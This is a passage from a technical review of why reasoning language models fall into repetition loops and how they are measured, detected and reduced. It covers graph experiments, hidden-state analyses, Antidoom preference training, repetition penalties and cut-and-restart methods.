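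Small errors like these only matter when decoding is nearly deterministic. If one path has a probability of 0.25 and the other four have 0.1875 each, greedy decoding always takes the most likely path. At T = 0.2, that path is chosen only 51% of the time, so the walk soon takes a different one. At T = 1, the trained model's walks averaged 29.56 nodes, almost the same as the 29.92 of the random walk it was trained on. Sampling therefore fixes the problem almost completely in this version of the task, whereas on the hard graph it left the walks nearly three times too long.

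An error in learning may not be to blame here. A perfect learner would give all five paths exactly the same probability on every visit. Greedy decoding would then have to break a tie, and if the software always broke ties the same way, the walk would take the same path forever. It would reach the goal only 20% of the time, less often than the imperfect model did. Errors that changed from visit to visit would help. The training data in this version require a random choice, which greedy decoding can't make, so the experiment is evidence against the decoding rule at least as much as against the model.

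Pipis and colleagues then changed the training walks to favour paths not yet tried. The first choice at the root was still random, but after that each visited path lost 0.1 in probability, which the unvisited paths shared equally. After one failed attempt, the tried path had a probability of 0.1 and each of the others had 0.225. A model trained on these walks never revisited a path under greedy decoding and reached the goal every time. Training data for mathematical reasoning would be harder to change in this way, because someone would have to recognise when two differently worded attempts follow the same approach.

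Persistent mistakes can also combine with a hard choice. In a graph with ten paths, the training walk took the correct path half the time and each of four wrong paths an eighth of the time. A perfect learner would go straight to the goal under greedy decoding. The trained model reached the goal in only 15.0% of cases and visited the path it took most often 16.89 times on average. At T = 1, accuracy rose to 79.8%.

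The probabilities may explain this. Suppose the model can't tell which path is correct but can recognise a wrong path it has already tried. In the training data, the tried path has a probability of 0.125. The other nine share the remaining 0.875, and since the model can't distinguish between them, it gives each about 0.097. The failed path is now the most probable, so greedy decoding takes it again. In this case, the model becomes more likely to repeat a particular mistake because it has correctly learned how often the walk repeats it.

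### Student and teacher continuing the same text

Pipis and colleagues looked for these mechanisms in real reasoning, using the two AIME problems on which OpenThinker3-1.5B looped under greedy decoding. They cut its responses at three points and had the student and its teacher, QwQ-32B, each continue the same text.

The first cut was in the problem about pairs of letters, just before the final loop. With greedy decoding, all five of the student's continuations got stuck. One of the teacher's two distinct continuations reached the correct answer, and the other missed a case. One of the insights GPT-5 looked for in the sampled continuations was that the last word can contain G only if no pair consists of two letters from H to L. Instead, the student kept explaining how a pair becomes a word, which is easy but doesn't help solve the problem.

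The other two cuts were in the problem about eight-digit numbers divisible by 22, where the student kept making the same mistake. It correctly worked out that the digits in the odd positions must add up to 18, and so must the digits in the even positions. But it then required the first three even-position digits to add up to 18 without the last one, which forced the last digit to be 0. The second cut came when the student first identified the contradiction. In all five greedy continuations, the teacher found the mistake at once and went on to the correct answer. The student repeated the mistake two or three more times before identifying it.

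Later in the original response, the student moved on to the case where the last digit is 2, which required three different digits from 1, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8 that add up to 17. It found all three such sets but kept checking them instead of moving to the next case. The third cut was in the middle of this loop.

Pipis and colleagues sampled 50 continuations of the letter-pair text from each model at T = 0.7. The teacher reached a key insight in 34 continuations and the student in 1. The table shows how many of 50 continuations GPT-5 judged to have made progress at each of the two later cuts. At the contradiction, progress meant correcting the mistake and continuing with valid reasoning. In the last loop, it meant finishing the count correctly.

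| Point where the text was cut | Temperature | Student | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divisibility, at the contradiction | 0.7 | 19 | 50 |
| Divisibility, at the contradiction | 1.0 | 21 | 48 |
| Divisibility, in the final loop | 0.7 | 10 | 34 |
| Divisibility, in the final loop | 1.0 | 27 | 42 |

The teacher made progress more often than the student at all three cuts and at both temperatures. Both models read the same text, so the difference must lie in the probabilities they assign to what comes next, and the student assigns too little probability to the useful steps. The account based on learning errors predicts this. The result also shows that, at least at the first two cuts, the student's loops weren't inevitable given what it had already written.

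The third cut fits the account less well. With greedy decoding, all five of the teacher's continuations entered the same loop as the student's, even though the teacher had solved the problem from the earlier cut. Between the two cuts, the student had repeated the same mistake several times and begun to repeat itself again. Pipis and colleagues suggest that this confused text may have caused the teacher to loop. If so, a model that rarely loops on its own can still loop when it continues text containing enough of another model's repetition, and its token probabilities at that point depend partly on the preceding text, not only on how well it learned to reason.

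They also suggest that QwQ-32B has learning errors of its own, even though it was trained by reinforcement learning. They argue that reinforcement learning is roughly like training a model on the best of several attempts. Those attempts are better than the model's typical work, so it may still fail to learn the hard steps in them. This is plausible, but their graph experiments don't test it, because all the models in those experiments learned by imitating walks.

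### From five paths to a chain of thought

The graph is an unusually hard test. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) describes the original task as a minimal textbook example of a task that defeats next-token learning. In an online *FAQ* about the pitfalls work, Nagarajan agrees that the striking failure requires paths that don't branch, and that language isn't like this. Mathematical text may therefore lack whatever makes the hard graph hard.

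That weakens the argument less than it may seem, because Proposition 3.1 requires only that the learner confuse the hard steps, for whatever reason, while an easy way back is available. In the test with smaller models, the difficulty came from a lack of capacity instead, and the same kind of loop appeared. Lack of capacity is a much more ordinary problem for a 1.5-billion-parameter model learning from a 32-billion-parameter one.

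A bigger gap is that nobody has measured n and p in a real chain of thought. On the graph, each action is one token with a known correct probability. In prose, a model can restate a problem or begin a proof in many ways, and Pipis and colleagues acknowledge that it is difficult to group these into distinct actions with reliable probabilities. The comparison between student and teacher shows that the student assigns too little probability to progress, but not that the missing probability is spread evenly over plausible alternatives, as the proposition requires. The student might instead assign a high probability to one wrong step, or overestimate the probability of the cyclic step, as the small graph models did.

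The two responses also come from the same student, and Pipis and colleagues use them as illustrations of looping, so the responses can't show how common each mechanism is. The wider comparison of loop rates between students and teachers supports the claim more strongly, but it can't distinguish between the mechanisms.

Cycles of digits fit the account less well, since Duan and colleagues found them about as often in models without reasoning training. Copying the last few digits might count as an easy action when the next digit is hard to calculate, but the graph experiments don't include a task like long division.

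Wolf and colleagues offer a different explanation for repeated mistakes. In their mathematical model, a reasoner marks one step as wrong after each failed attempt, which lowers that step's logit by a fixed amount. If it often identifies the earliest wrong step, the number of attempts it needs grows only polynomially with the length of the solution. But if it finds errors only in the second half of an n-step solution, its chance of getting the first step right can stay the same for as many as 2^(n/2) attempts, because it never lowers the logit of the wrong first step.

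OpenThinker3's trouble with divisibility by 22 looks much like this. The model detected the contradiction at the end of its argument but not the faulty equation that produced it, so it had no basis for choosing differently the next time. On this view, a model that is bad at locating errors could repeat a mistake even without the persistent bias that Pipis and colleagues found on the graph. Training it to find where an attempt went wrong might then help more than training it to prefer untried approaches.

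Sampling also helps less with these repeated mistakes in real models than it did on the graph. When the graph's only fault was a slight persistent preference, accuracy was about 99% at every positive temperature tested. But the models that Wolf and colleagues tested on the AIME still often returned to rejected steps under nucleus sampling, so these models' preferences are probably stronger than a few percentage points. Pipis and colleagues similarly consider the divisibility example closer to the ten-path graph, where a hard choice and a persistent mistake reinforce each other.

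## What happens inside a model as it enters a loop

The text already written may help cause a loop, as seemed to happen when QwQ-32B continued the student's confused work. Duan and colleagues looked for signs of this inside two models, R1-Distill-Qwen-14B and Qwen3-8B. A language model processes text in a stack of layers, and each layer represents every token as a long list of numbers called a hidden state. The model computes its next-token probabilities from the hidden state at the last layer. The team compared hidden states over the course of a response, which let them follow a loop from before its first repeated sentence until long afterwards.

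### Before the words repeat

Duan and colleagues built a reasoning graph from the sentence clusters they used to find semantic loops. For each looping response, they averaged the last-layer hidden states within each sentence, then sorted the sentences into 200 groups with k-means, a standard clustering method. Each group is a node in the graph, and each move from one sentence to the next is an arrow between nodes, so a response that keeps repeating one idea cycles among a few nodes.

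In the responses the team plotted, the path began to circle before the model repeated any sentence word for word. OpenThinker3-1.5B's letter-pair response also entered a semantic loop first and a textual loop later. Many sentences in the recurring groups expressed doubt. One group from R1-Distill-Qwen-14B included "Wait, let me think differently" and "Wait, maybe I misread the problem", and one from Qwen3-8B included "I'm stuck".

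The graphs alone are limited evidence, because the team shows only a few responses from each model. A response with more than 200 sentences also has to reuse some groups even if the model is making progress, so only a regular cycle suggests that it is stuck.

Words such as "But", "Wait" and "Alternatively" tend to appear where the model's entropy is high. Duan and colleagues compared 50 looping and 50 non-looping responses and found that these words were densest in the stretch just before the text began to repeat. A model draws on earlier text through attention, which gives every earlier token a weight for each new token, with the weights adding up to 1. The words' share of attention also peaked in that same stretch.

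Duan and colleagues conclude that words such as "Wait" trigger statement loops by taking up too much attention, but their evidence is only correlational. A model that is stuck would probably write "Wait" more often and also be more likely to loop, even if the word itself had no effect. The attention result adds less support than it seems to, because a passage with twice as many of these words would give them a larger combined share of attention even if the weight on each stayed the same. Testing the claim would require removing or replacing the words and checking whether the model still loops.

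Flaws in the questions may also cause some of the doubt. One of Qwen3-8B's sentences is a conclusion that a puzzle has no solution, even though the problem states that it has one. At least one LoopBench question really has no solution, so a model may keep reconsidering it for that reason.

Numerical loops seem to start differently. Duan and colleagues attribute them to calculations that produce long, regular expansions, such as a square root with a run of zeros. The recent text fills with a repeating pattern, which the model continues.

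### High confidence without progress

When the text starts to repeat, entropy drops towards zero and the probability of the most likely token jumps. Duan and colleagues saw this in both models and in both kinds of loop. In responses that didn't loop, the two measures kept fluctuating. When a model chooses between two tokens, a 60 to 40 split has an entropy of 0.97 bits, a 99 to 1 split has 0.08 bits, and a 99.99 to 0.01 split has 0.0015 bits.

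A looping model predicts each token with near certainty while making no progress on the problem. The next token is easy to predict because the same sentence is already in the text many times. Entropy measures uncertainty about the next token, not about the answer. Shortly before a statement loop, the model writes sentences that express doubt, and nothing in the loop resolves it. Lowering the temperature favours probable tokens even more, which helps when they tend to be good steps but not when they are probable only because of repetition.

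*Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models*, a 2026 survey, offers one explanation for why a model's uncertainty gives way to confidence. It cites work by Ivgi and colleagues that treats repetition as a fallback: when a model can't identify a plausible continuation, it returns to earlier text, where its entropy is low. This explanation fits the order of events that Duan and colleagues observed, but the order alone can't confirm it.

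Duan and colleagues describe the change as a model enters a loop as sudden, while Pipis and colleagues describe it as more gradual. In OpenThinker3-1.5B's two AIME responses, the next-token probabilities looked fairly normal when the final loop began, and the highest rose towards 1 as the loop continued. The two teams may be marking the start of the loop at different points. The final loop in the letter-pair problem began with close variants of one sentence, whereas Duan and colleagues mark the start where tokens begin to repeat.

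Duan and colleagues also compared the hidden states, which are lists of numbers, for the same token in successive cycles, such as a "But" that opens a paragraph. They measured the distance between the lists and their cosine similarity, which equals 1 when two lists point in the same direction. As the loop went on, the distance fell almost to zero and the similarity approached 1.

The hidden states change so little between cycles that the model behaves almost as if its full input were repeating. This helps explain why a real loop resembles a finite-state one, even though the full input never recurs. The measurement can't show whether the similar states sustain the loop or merely result from it, because identical words in nearly identical contexts should produce similar hidden states anyway.

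The team then trained three types of classifier to distinguish looping text from normal text by its hidden states. The simplest, a linear classifier, multiplies each number in the hidden state by a learned weight and adds up the results. All three were at least 99% accurate for both models. This isn't very surprising once a loop is established, since its hidden states are nearly identical.

*Word Salad Chopper* (2025) reports similar results on more ordinary questions. Its linear classifier, applied to the hidden state at each paragraph break, detected repetitive passages from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with 90% to 94% accuracy under greedy decoding. At a temperature of 0.6, accuracy was 78% on the 2025 AIME and between 88% and 94% on the other three benchmarks.

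The paper calls models trapped in such loops "self-aware", which goes beyond this evidence. The hidden states contain information about repetition, but researchers had to train a classifier on labelled examples to extract it. The result doesn't show that the model uses this information, and its continued looping suggests that it doesn't use it effectively.

### Predicting a loop before it starts

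The linear classifier also reacts to some sentences written before a statement loop begins, so Duan and colleagues used it to build an early-warning system. For each sentence i, the classifier produces a score x_i, which is positive when the hidden state looks more like a loop than like normal reasoning. The system keeps a running total:

```
S_i = max(0, S_(i−1) + x_i − r)
```

Here r is the average score in responses that don't loop. A sentence that scores above r raises the total, and one that scores below r lowers it, though never below 0. The alarm goes off when the total stays above a threshold for three to five sentences in a row, depending on the model.

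The team tested the system on LoopBench with greedy decoding, using equal numbers of looping and non-looping responses, at least 50 of each per model.

| Model | Loops flagged in advance | False alarms in normal responses | Average warning in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 74% | 24% | 1,664 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 76% | 34% | 1,872 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 76% | 28% | 1,865 |
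| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 72% | 30% | 1,306 |
| Qwen3-8B | 64% | 30% | 1,815 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 76% | 32% | 1,751 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 74% | 28% | 1,421 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 72% | 26% | 1,456 |

Alarms were two to three times as common before loops as in normal responses, which supports the claim that hidden states change before the words repeat. Requiring several sentences above the threshold before raising an alarm also helped. When one sentence was enough, the system flagged 72% to 86% of loops but raised false alarms in 40% to 62% of normal responses.

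The detection rates are probably somewhat too high, because any alarm before the loop counts as a success, even an unrelated one. Alarms went off in 30% of Qwen3-8B's normal responses. If unrelated alarms went off in the same share of its looping responses, the system would need to detect only about 49% of the loops to reach the reported 64%, since 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.49 is about 0.64. The average warning also includes only loops flagged in advance, so late and missed detections don't reduce it.

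The false-alarm rates of 24% to 34% are higher than the calibration would suggest. Duan and colleagues sampled 50 normal responses per model and set the threshold at 1.2 to 1.5 times the highest total among them. If the test responses were similar, only about 1 in 51 should exceed even that highest total, let alone the threshold. The higher rates suggest that the test responses differed in some way, perhaps in length, so the system may need recalibrating for each kind of task.

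False alarms would also matter more in ordinary use, where loops are rarer. If 5% of responses looped and the rates for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B stayed the same, only about 14% of alarms would come before a real loop.

### Attention to the repeated text

Attention may help sustain a loop once it has started. Duan and colleagues found that their two models gave most of their attention to the first few tokens in the context and to the most recent ones (defined as the last 128), a pattern they call V-shaped. The first tokens are known as attention sinks because they tend to receive a lot of attention whatever they contain.

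The model bases each prediction largely on the most recent tokens. This does no harm in normal writing, but in a loop those tokens are copies of the repeated text. Each new copy adds to the repeated text that the model attends to.

One likely mechanism is induction heads, parts of the attention system that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and make the token that followed it more likely. *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* also describes "repetition neurons", identified by Hiraoka and Inui, which detect repeated patterns in the middle layers and strengthen copying in the higher ones. According to the survey, later work by Doan and colleagues suggests that these neurons often respond to signals from induction heads.

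Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *LoopGuard*, explain mathematically how the attention pattern can persist while the text grows. Many models, including the Qwen and Llama families, use rotary position embeddings. With these, the attention score between tokens at positions t and i depends on their internal representations and on the distance between them, t − i, but not on their absolute positions. In a loop that repeats every P tokens, moving both positions back by P leads to nearly the same two representations at the same distance:

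```
score(t, i) ≈ score(t − P, i − P)
```

The attention pattern therefore moves forward with the loop and barely changes from cycle to cycle. The approximation's error is small when the representations differ little between cycles, as Duan and colleagues' measurements suggest they do. But the argument applies only once a loop exists, so it doesn't explain how one starts.

Duan and colleagues report that attention to the repeated text rises during a loop, but this evidence is also correlational, and part of the rise could occur because there is more repeated text. *LoopGuard* adds an experiment in which software deletes the repeated passages from the model's cache, which stores the representations of earlier tokens that attention uses.

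On prompts designed to cause loops, this cut the loop rates of Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-1B from at least 93.5% to under 3%. Keeping only the first tokens and a window of recent ones, the two ends of the V, left the loop rate at 97% or more. Access to the repeated text therefore seems necessary for most of these loops to continue. This is consistent with Farid's argument that the text already written keeps a model in a loop.

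However, the software also thinned out the rest of the context, so the experiment doesn't isolate a particular attention pattern. Xu and colleagues tested small models with greedy decoding on data extraction and repeated self-correction, so the results may not carry over to long mathematical reasoning.

### The effect of a few looping examples

Pipis and colleagues tested whether training data could make a model more confident as it repeats itself. They reused the hard graph, where a reset at the root sends the walk back to the start, and replaced a random 0.1% of the 2 million training walks (about 2,000) with walks that only alternated between the start and the root.

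With the looping examples in the training data, the probability of a reset under greedy decoding rose towards 1 over successive visits to the root in most of the 4,000 test walks. Without them, it stayed near 0.3 when the training walks explored wrong paths and generally drifted down when they didn't. Because only the training data differed, this is causal evidence, unlike the findings on hidden states and attention in large models.

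A short calculation shows why so few examples are enough. An ordinary training walk goes from the start to the root with probability 0.7 and then resets with probability 0.3, so it makes this round trip with probability 0.21. A looping walk makes it every time. Each round trip therefore multiplies the odds that the walk is a looping one by 1/0.21, or almost 5. If a walk has consisted only of such round trips, a perfect learner would assign the next reset these probabilities:

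| Round trips so far | Probability of another reset |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.32 |
| 4 | 0.60 |
| 6 | 0.96 |
| 8 | More than 0.99 |

A model that had learned this data perfectly would also show the growing confidence, so it isn't necessarily an error in learning. But that model wouldn't enter the loop under greedy decoding, because the correct edge is more probable than a reset on the first visit. In this experiment, an error in learning starts the loop, and the looping examples make it harder to leave.

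Pipis and colleagues call the effect a catalyst. At a temperature of 0.2, in the version without exploration, the looping examples raised the average number of root-to-start returns from 6.16 to 33.52, and accuracy fell from 19.83% to 9.95%.

The effect was weaker in the task where the model's only fault was a slight, persistent preference for one path, and it took 1% looping examples to produce a similar build-up. Under greedy decoding, the average probability of the most visited path then rose from 0.21 on the first visit to 0.80 on the tenth. At T = 0.2, looping increased only slightly, because random draws usually broke the repetition before confidence could build. When the training walks favoured untried paths, the model didn't loop under greedy decoding in the first place, and the looping examples didn't change its accuracy.

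Pipis and colleagues suggest that a few highly repetitive documents in a large model's training data could have the same effect. They haven't tested this on a large model, but it fits the older finding in *Learning to Break the Loop* that repetition makes even random strings more probable. That finding suggests that models learn to continue repetition in general.

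## Attempts to remove loops, and what they reveal about low temperature

Raising the temperature reduces loops, but it also changes every other choice the model makes. If a model scores better at a higher temperature, the gain could come from fewer loops, more variety, or both. Removing loops at a fixed temperature helps separate these explanations. If low temperatures then give the best scores, looping was probably their main problem.

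Liquid AI's *Reducing Doom Loops with Final Token Preference Optimization*, published in July 2026, comes closest to this experiment. It describes a training method called Antidoom, which changes the model's preferences at the point where a loop begins.

### How Antidoom works

Liquid AI starts by running the model at a low temperature on prompts that tend to cause loops. Its software searches the responses for a passage that repeats at least four times and covers at least 60 characters, then finds the first token of the first repeat. If the model keeps repeating "Wait, let me check the sum", that token is the second "Wait". At that point the text contains only one copy of the sentence, so repetition hasn't yet made the next copy almost certain.

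The software then keeps up to 20 plausible alternatives from the other tokens to which the model gave a high probability at that position. Each training example consists of the text so far, the token to avoid, and these alternatives. In an early checkpoint of LFM2.5-2.6B, the most common token to start a loop was "the", at 11.4%, followed by "So" at 4.5%, "Alternatively" at 3.2% and "Wait" at 2.6%. Liquid AI reduces the share of the most common loop-starting tokens in the training set, because suppressing them too strongly harms reasoning.

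The training method, final token preference optimization, raises the alternatives above the rejected token while holding the rest of the vocabulary close to its original scores. *Jais 3* (2026), a technical report on a family of Arabic-centred models that went through the same kind of training, gives the formula. If D is an alternative's logit minus the rejected token's logit, that alternative contributes:

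```
loss = w × log(1 + e^(2 − D)),   where w = (2 − D) / 2, kept between 0 and 1
```

An alternative whose logit is 1 below the rejected token's adds 3.05 to the loss. A lead of 1 adds 0.66 and a lead of 2 adds nothing, so this term stops widening the gap once the alternative is clearly ahead. A second term penalises changes to all the other logits. The logits of the rejected token and its alternatives can each move by 0.5 without penalty.

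Even that small change has a large effect at low temperatures. Suppose the token that starts the loop has a probability of 60% and the only alternative has 40%, and training lowers the first token's logit by 0.5 and raises the other's by 0.5.

| Temperature | Chance of starting the loop before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 60% | 36% |
| 0.6 | 66% | 27% |
| 0.1 | 98% | 0.3% |
| Greedy decoding | 100% | 0% |

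The training only needs to make another token more probable than the loop token, because sampling at low temperature strongly favors the most probable token. This may be why Liquid AI can stop training early, when the alternatives beat the rejected token only about 35% of the time. Stopping there typically cut loop rates from between 20% and 30% to 1% or 2%. Longer training tended to damage the model and often created new loops.

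### Scores by temperature after Antidoom

On hard mathematics and coding prompts, the early LFM2.5-2.6B checkpoint looped in 10.2% of responses before training and in 1.4% afterwards. In Qwen3.5-4B, the loop rate under greedy decoding fell from 22.9% to 1%.

Before training, the LFM checkpoint looped less and scored higher on benchmarks as temperature rose, which is the usual argument for sampling. After training, scores were higher overall, near-greedy decoding did best, and T = 1.0 did worse. Qwen3.5-4B showed the same pattern, with the largest gains at low temperatures. Liquid AI concludes that people may have credited high temperatures with better exploration when the main benefit was avoiding loops.

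This is what one would expect if low temperature makes loops more likely but also protects the model from unlikely mistakes. Suppose a chain of thought has 1,000 steps at which the model gives a damaging token a 1% chance. Sampling at T = 1 picks about ten damaging tokens per response. At T = 0.5, if there is only one alternative token at each step, sampling picks about one damaging token per ten responses. Looping can hide this advantage until the loops are removed.

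The result is the best direct evidence that low temperature need not hurt a reasoning model, but it comes from a developer testing its own method on two small models. The comparison may also slightly favour low temperatures, because the training examples come from low-temperature responses and the same change in logits has its greatest effect at low temperature, as the table shows. Liquid AI attributes the higher scores entirely to the reduction in loops, since the training teaches no new mathematics or programming. That is plausible, but the training may also discourage restarts that waste tokens without becoming exact loops.

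### The same training on models up to 375 billion parameters

The Jais team tested the method much more broadly. It trained six models with the same objective and settings, then measured loops on 3,061 prompts that it hadn't used to find training examples. Each figure below is an average over temperatures of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, with a budget of 22,000 tokens.

| Model | Loop rate after supervised fine-tuning | After token preference training | After reinforcement learning |
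|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 billion parameters | 31.1% | 1.2% | 0.2% |
| 3.7 billion | 15.9% | 0.9% | 0.4% |
| 7 billion | 14.1% | 1.5% | 1.1% |
| 32 billion | 6.5% | 0.4% | 0.3% |
| 36 billion, about 4 billion active per token | 9.9% | 1.4% | 0.6% |
| 375 billion, about 23 billion active per token | 5.4% | 1.9% | 0.8% |

Supervised fine-tuning, which trains models to imitate example responses, had increased looping in all six models, from 16.5% to 31.1% in the 0.9-billion-parameter one. This fits the view that imperfect imitation causes loops, although the team didn't vary the examples to test it. Larger models generally looped less, but Pipis and colleagues argue that using a bigger model isn't a satisfactory remedy, because much of the appeal of long reasoning is that it lets small models perform well.

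The token preference training also removed the link between loops and low temperature. Before training, the 7-billion-parameter model looped in 18.8% of responses at T = 0.1 and 7.7% at T = 0.6. Afterwards, the rate was 1.1–1.9% at all three temperatures and rose slightly with temperature. The other five models showed the same reversal. Across the family, the rate at T = 0.1 fell from 7.0–37.5% to 0.1–1.6%. Low temperature therefore amplifies the model's existing preference at these positions, and a short round of training can change that preference.

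The training raised the 7-billion-parameter model's average on Arabic benchmarks by about two points. This gain doesn't confirm Liquid AI's comparison, because a single average can't show which temperature works best once the loops are gone. The Jais team still recommends T = 0.7 for Arabic and 1.0 for English when the released models are thinking at length, and describes its tests at lower temperatures as a stress test. The models' reinforcement learning used T = 1.0, which may partly explain the recommendation.

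### Preference training and reinforcement learning on whole responses

Liquid AI had already reduced looping in a smaller model, *LFM2.5-1.2B-Thinking*, by comparing whole responses instead of single tokens. Its researchers generated five sampled responses and one greedy response to each prompt. A language model graded them, and the highest-scoring response became the preferred example. If any response looped, it became the rejected example whatever its grade. The researchers also penalised repeated n-grams early in the reinforcement learning that followed.

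The loop rate was 14.98% after supervised fine-tuning, 4.32% after preference training and 0.36% after reinforcement learning. The n-gram penalty may not be the only cause of the last drop, because reinforcement learning also rewards correct answers, and a response that loops until its budget runs out never gives one.

*Jais 3* offers some support for that explanation. Its reward for following instructions includes a penalty for repetition, but the software scores only the answer, not the reasoning before it. A response that loops in its reasoning until it reaches the length limit has no answer and earns zero. In mathematics and coding, any response cut off at 16,384 tokens also earns zero. Looping fell further in all six models even though the repetition penalty did not cover reasoning, but it was already rare by then. A light round of reinforcement learning had barely changed looping in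 Phi-4-reasoning, so the amount and kind of training probably matter.

Liquid AI recommends T = 0.1, top-p = 0.1 and a repetition penalty of 1.05 for the finished 1.2-billion-parameter model. This top-p setting keeps only the most probable token whenever that token has a probability of at least 10%, so the recommended settings are almost the same as greedy decoding with a weak repetition penalty. A developer can therefore release a reasoning model meant for near-deterministic use if it trains the model not to loop.

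### Fewer loops, but not always an answer

Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues (2026) tested Antidoom independently in *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?*. They trained Qwen3.5-4B with it and ran the untrained and trained models on 400 separate prompts at T = 0.01, with a limit of 4,000 tokens. According to Antidoom's own detector, the model looped on 181 of the prompts before training and on none afterward.

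Only 68 of those 181 responses ended naturally, and the other 113 still reached the token limit. Across all 400 prompts, the number that ended naturally doubled from 95 to 189, so the training restored progress in many cases, but in fewer than the loop rate alone suggested. The limit was short for a reasoning model, so some of the 113 may have been on their way to an answer. Others may have been restating an idea in new words, which the detector would miss.

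The detector's coverage matters because the Jais team used it both to find training examples and to measure the result. Lazaridis and colleagues asked people to judge 81 responses without seeing the software's results. The reviewers found repetition in 44 of them, and Antidoom's detector caught 26 of those, with one false alarm. It missed lists that had started repeating one item, and some long repeated blocks. The researchers chose the 81 responses to cover different kinds of failure, so the share it missed doesn't apply to ordinary use. Still, a model with a measured loop rate near 1% may repeat itself in ways the detector misses.

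The independent test also confirmed that stopping training early matters. The early-stopped Qwen model matched or slightly exceeded the original on most of seven general benchmarks under deterministic decoding. A version trained on the full set looped on 26 of the 400 prompts, and its GSM8K score fell from 88.2% to 15.4%.

The same procedure did not reduce looping overall on Gemma 4 E4B, a small Google model. It looped in 18 of 96 test responses both before and after training, with four loops fixed and four new ones. The search had produced only 2,080 training examples, compared with 20,000 for Qwen. Many of this model's failures are lists that end up repeating one entry, so there may have been little for the detector to find.

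### What repetition penalties cost

A repetition penalty requires no training or change in temperature, so it would be an easy way to run a model at low temperature if it did no other damage. *Word Salad Chopper* tested three kinds of penalty on R1-Distill-Qwen-7B at T = 0.6. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. MATH-500 is a set of 500 competition-style problems.

| Setting | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AIME 2025 | GPQA Diamond |
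|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 89.8 | 90.8 | 37.9 | 43.4 |
| Repetition penalty | 86.1 | 87.2 | 25.8 | 49.5 |
| Presence penalty | 89.6 | 89.8 | 41.7 | 48.5 |
| Frequency penalty | 78.5 | 43.8 | 13.3 | 36.9 |

The frequency penalty did the most harm, probably because it grows with every use. At a strength of 0.1, a word that the model has used 200 times has its logit lowered by 20, and a long solution has to reuse its numbers and symbols. The repetition penalty lowered all three mathematics scores but raised the GPQA score. The presence penalty made little difference to GSM8K and MATH-500 and may have helped on the other two tests. With 198 GPQA questions, a difference of 5 or 6 points could be due to chance. The results also depend on the strength of each penalty, so they don't show that every weaker penalty would fail.

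A penalty can cause mistakes in code. Lazaridis and colleagues asked Gemma 4 E4B 30 times for a long Rust program. With no penalty or a penalty of 1.15, all 30 responses passed their check for valid code. At 1.30, 22 responses ran to the limit, and at least 20 of those contained corrupted code. After using the command `writeln!` several times, the model began to write `writable!`, which doesn't exist. The larger Gemma 4 31B did not have this problem at any of the three settings, perhaps because it gives the correct commands a bigger lead over the alternatives.

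A more selective rule called DRY penalises a token only if it would extend a sequence that has already appeared, and the penalty grows with the length of the match. Chen and Wang found that it lowered reasoning accuracy by up to 14.2 points, because sound reasoning also repeats long expressions. DRY can also fail to stop loops, because certain tokens, known as breakers, reset the length of the match. In a loop full of breakers, the penalty never exceeds a fixed limit. Breakers and loops are both most common in structured output such as tables and code. With default settings, Qwen3-4B looped on 21% of structured prompts and on none of the prose prompts.

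Chen and Wang's modified rule, DRY-C, eliminated loops that ran to the output limit in five models. It reduced reasoning accuracy no further than DRY does, but it did not recover the accuracy lost with DRY. A user who needs exact repetition, as in algebra, may do better with a model trained to avoid loops than with any of these penalties.

### Cutting off the repetition and restarting

Another approach interrupts the loop after it begins. When the paragraph classifier in *Word Salad Chopper* flags two paragraphs in a row as repetitive, the software deletes the repetition, adds a prompt to continue, and gives the model a fixed number of further tokens to finish. The team trained the classifier on 1,000 reasoning traces. They used an embedding model, which represents texts as lists of numbers, to find paragraphs in these traces that were nearly identical to earlier ones.

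On GPQA Diamond with greedy decoding, the method shortened the average response of R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B from 23,449 tokens to 10,004. The team ran it both with greedy decoding and at T = 0.6, so the results also show how much accuracy greedy decoding still loses with the method applied. The table again gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model and test | Greedy | Greedy with cut and restart | T = 0.6 | T = 0.6 with cut and restart |
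|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, MATH-500 | 72.2 | 72.6 | 81.6 | 80.4 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, MATH-500 | 87.6 | 86.8 | 90.8 | 90.4 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, MATH-500 | 79.2 | 80.4 | 83.6 | 83.8 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, GPQA Diamond | 32.8 | 31.8 | 35.9 | 35.4 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GPQA Diamond | 45.0 | 42.4 | 43.4 | 43.4 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, GPQA Diamond | 38.9 | 38.9 | 44.4 | 44.4 |

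On MATH-500, greedy decoding was worse than sampling for all three models. Cutting the repeated text made the responses shorter but hardly more accurate, so the gap stayed much the same. For the smallest model, it shrank only from 9.4 points to 7.8. This result doesn't necessarily contradict Liquid AI's, because the two remedies act at different points. Antidoom changes the choice that would have started the loop, so the model can use its whole token budget. The cut comes after the model is already stuck, and leaves it with the same tendencies, the same earlier reasoning and a limited number of tokens. Some responses fell back into a loop after the restart.

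The study also adds to the evidence that sampling lets a model escape a loop. With greedy decoding, 82% of the 7-billion-parameter model's paragraphs on the AIME were repetitive after the point where the software would cut, compared with 14% at T = 0.6. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, 60% were still repetitive at T = 0.6. The paper's claim that a model rarely gets out of a loop unaided therefore holds for greedy decoding, but not for the larger model at T = 0.6 on the AIME.

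Intervening can also do harm if the model would have recovered on its own. At T = 0.6, cutting off the 7-billion-parameter model's responses without letting it continue lowered its GSM8K score from 89.8% to 78.2%. The restart recovered nearly all of the loss. Predicting a loop before it starts might preserve more useful reasoning, but Duan and colleagues optimised their early-warning system only for statement loops, and they describe it as a way to limit the problem during generation, not a cure.

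### Editing the attention cache

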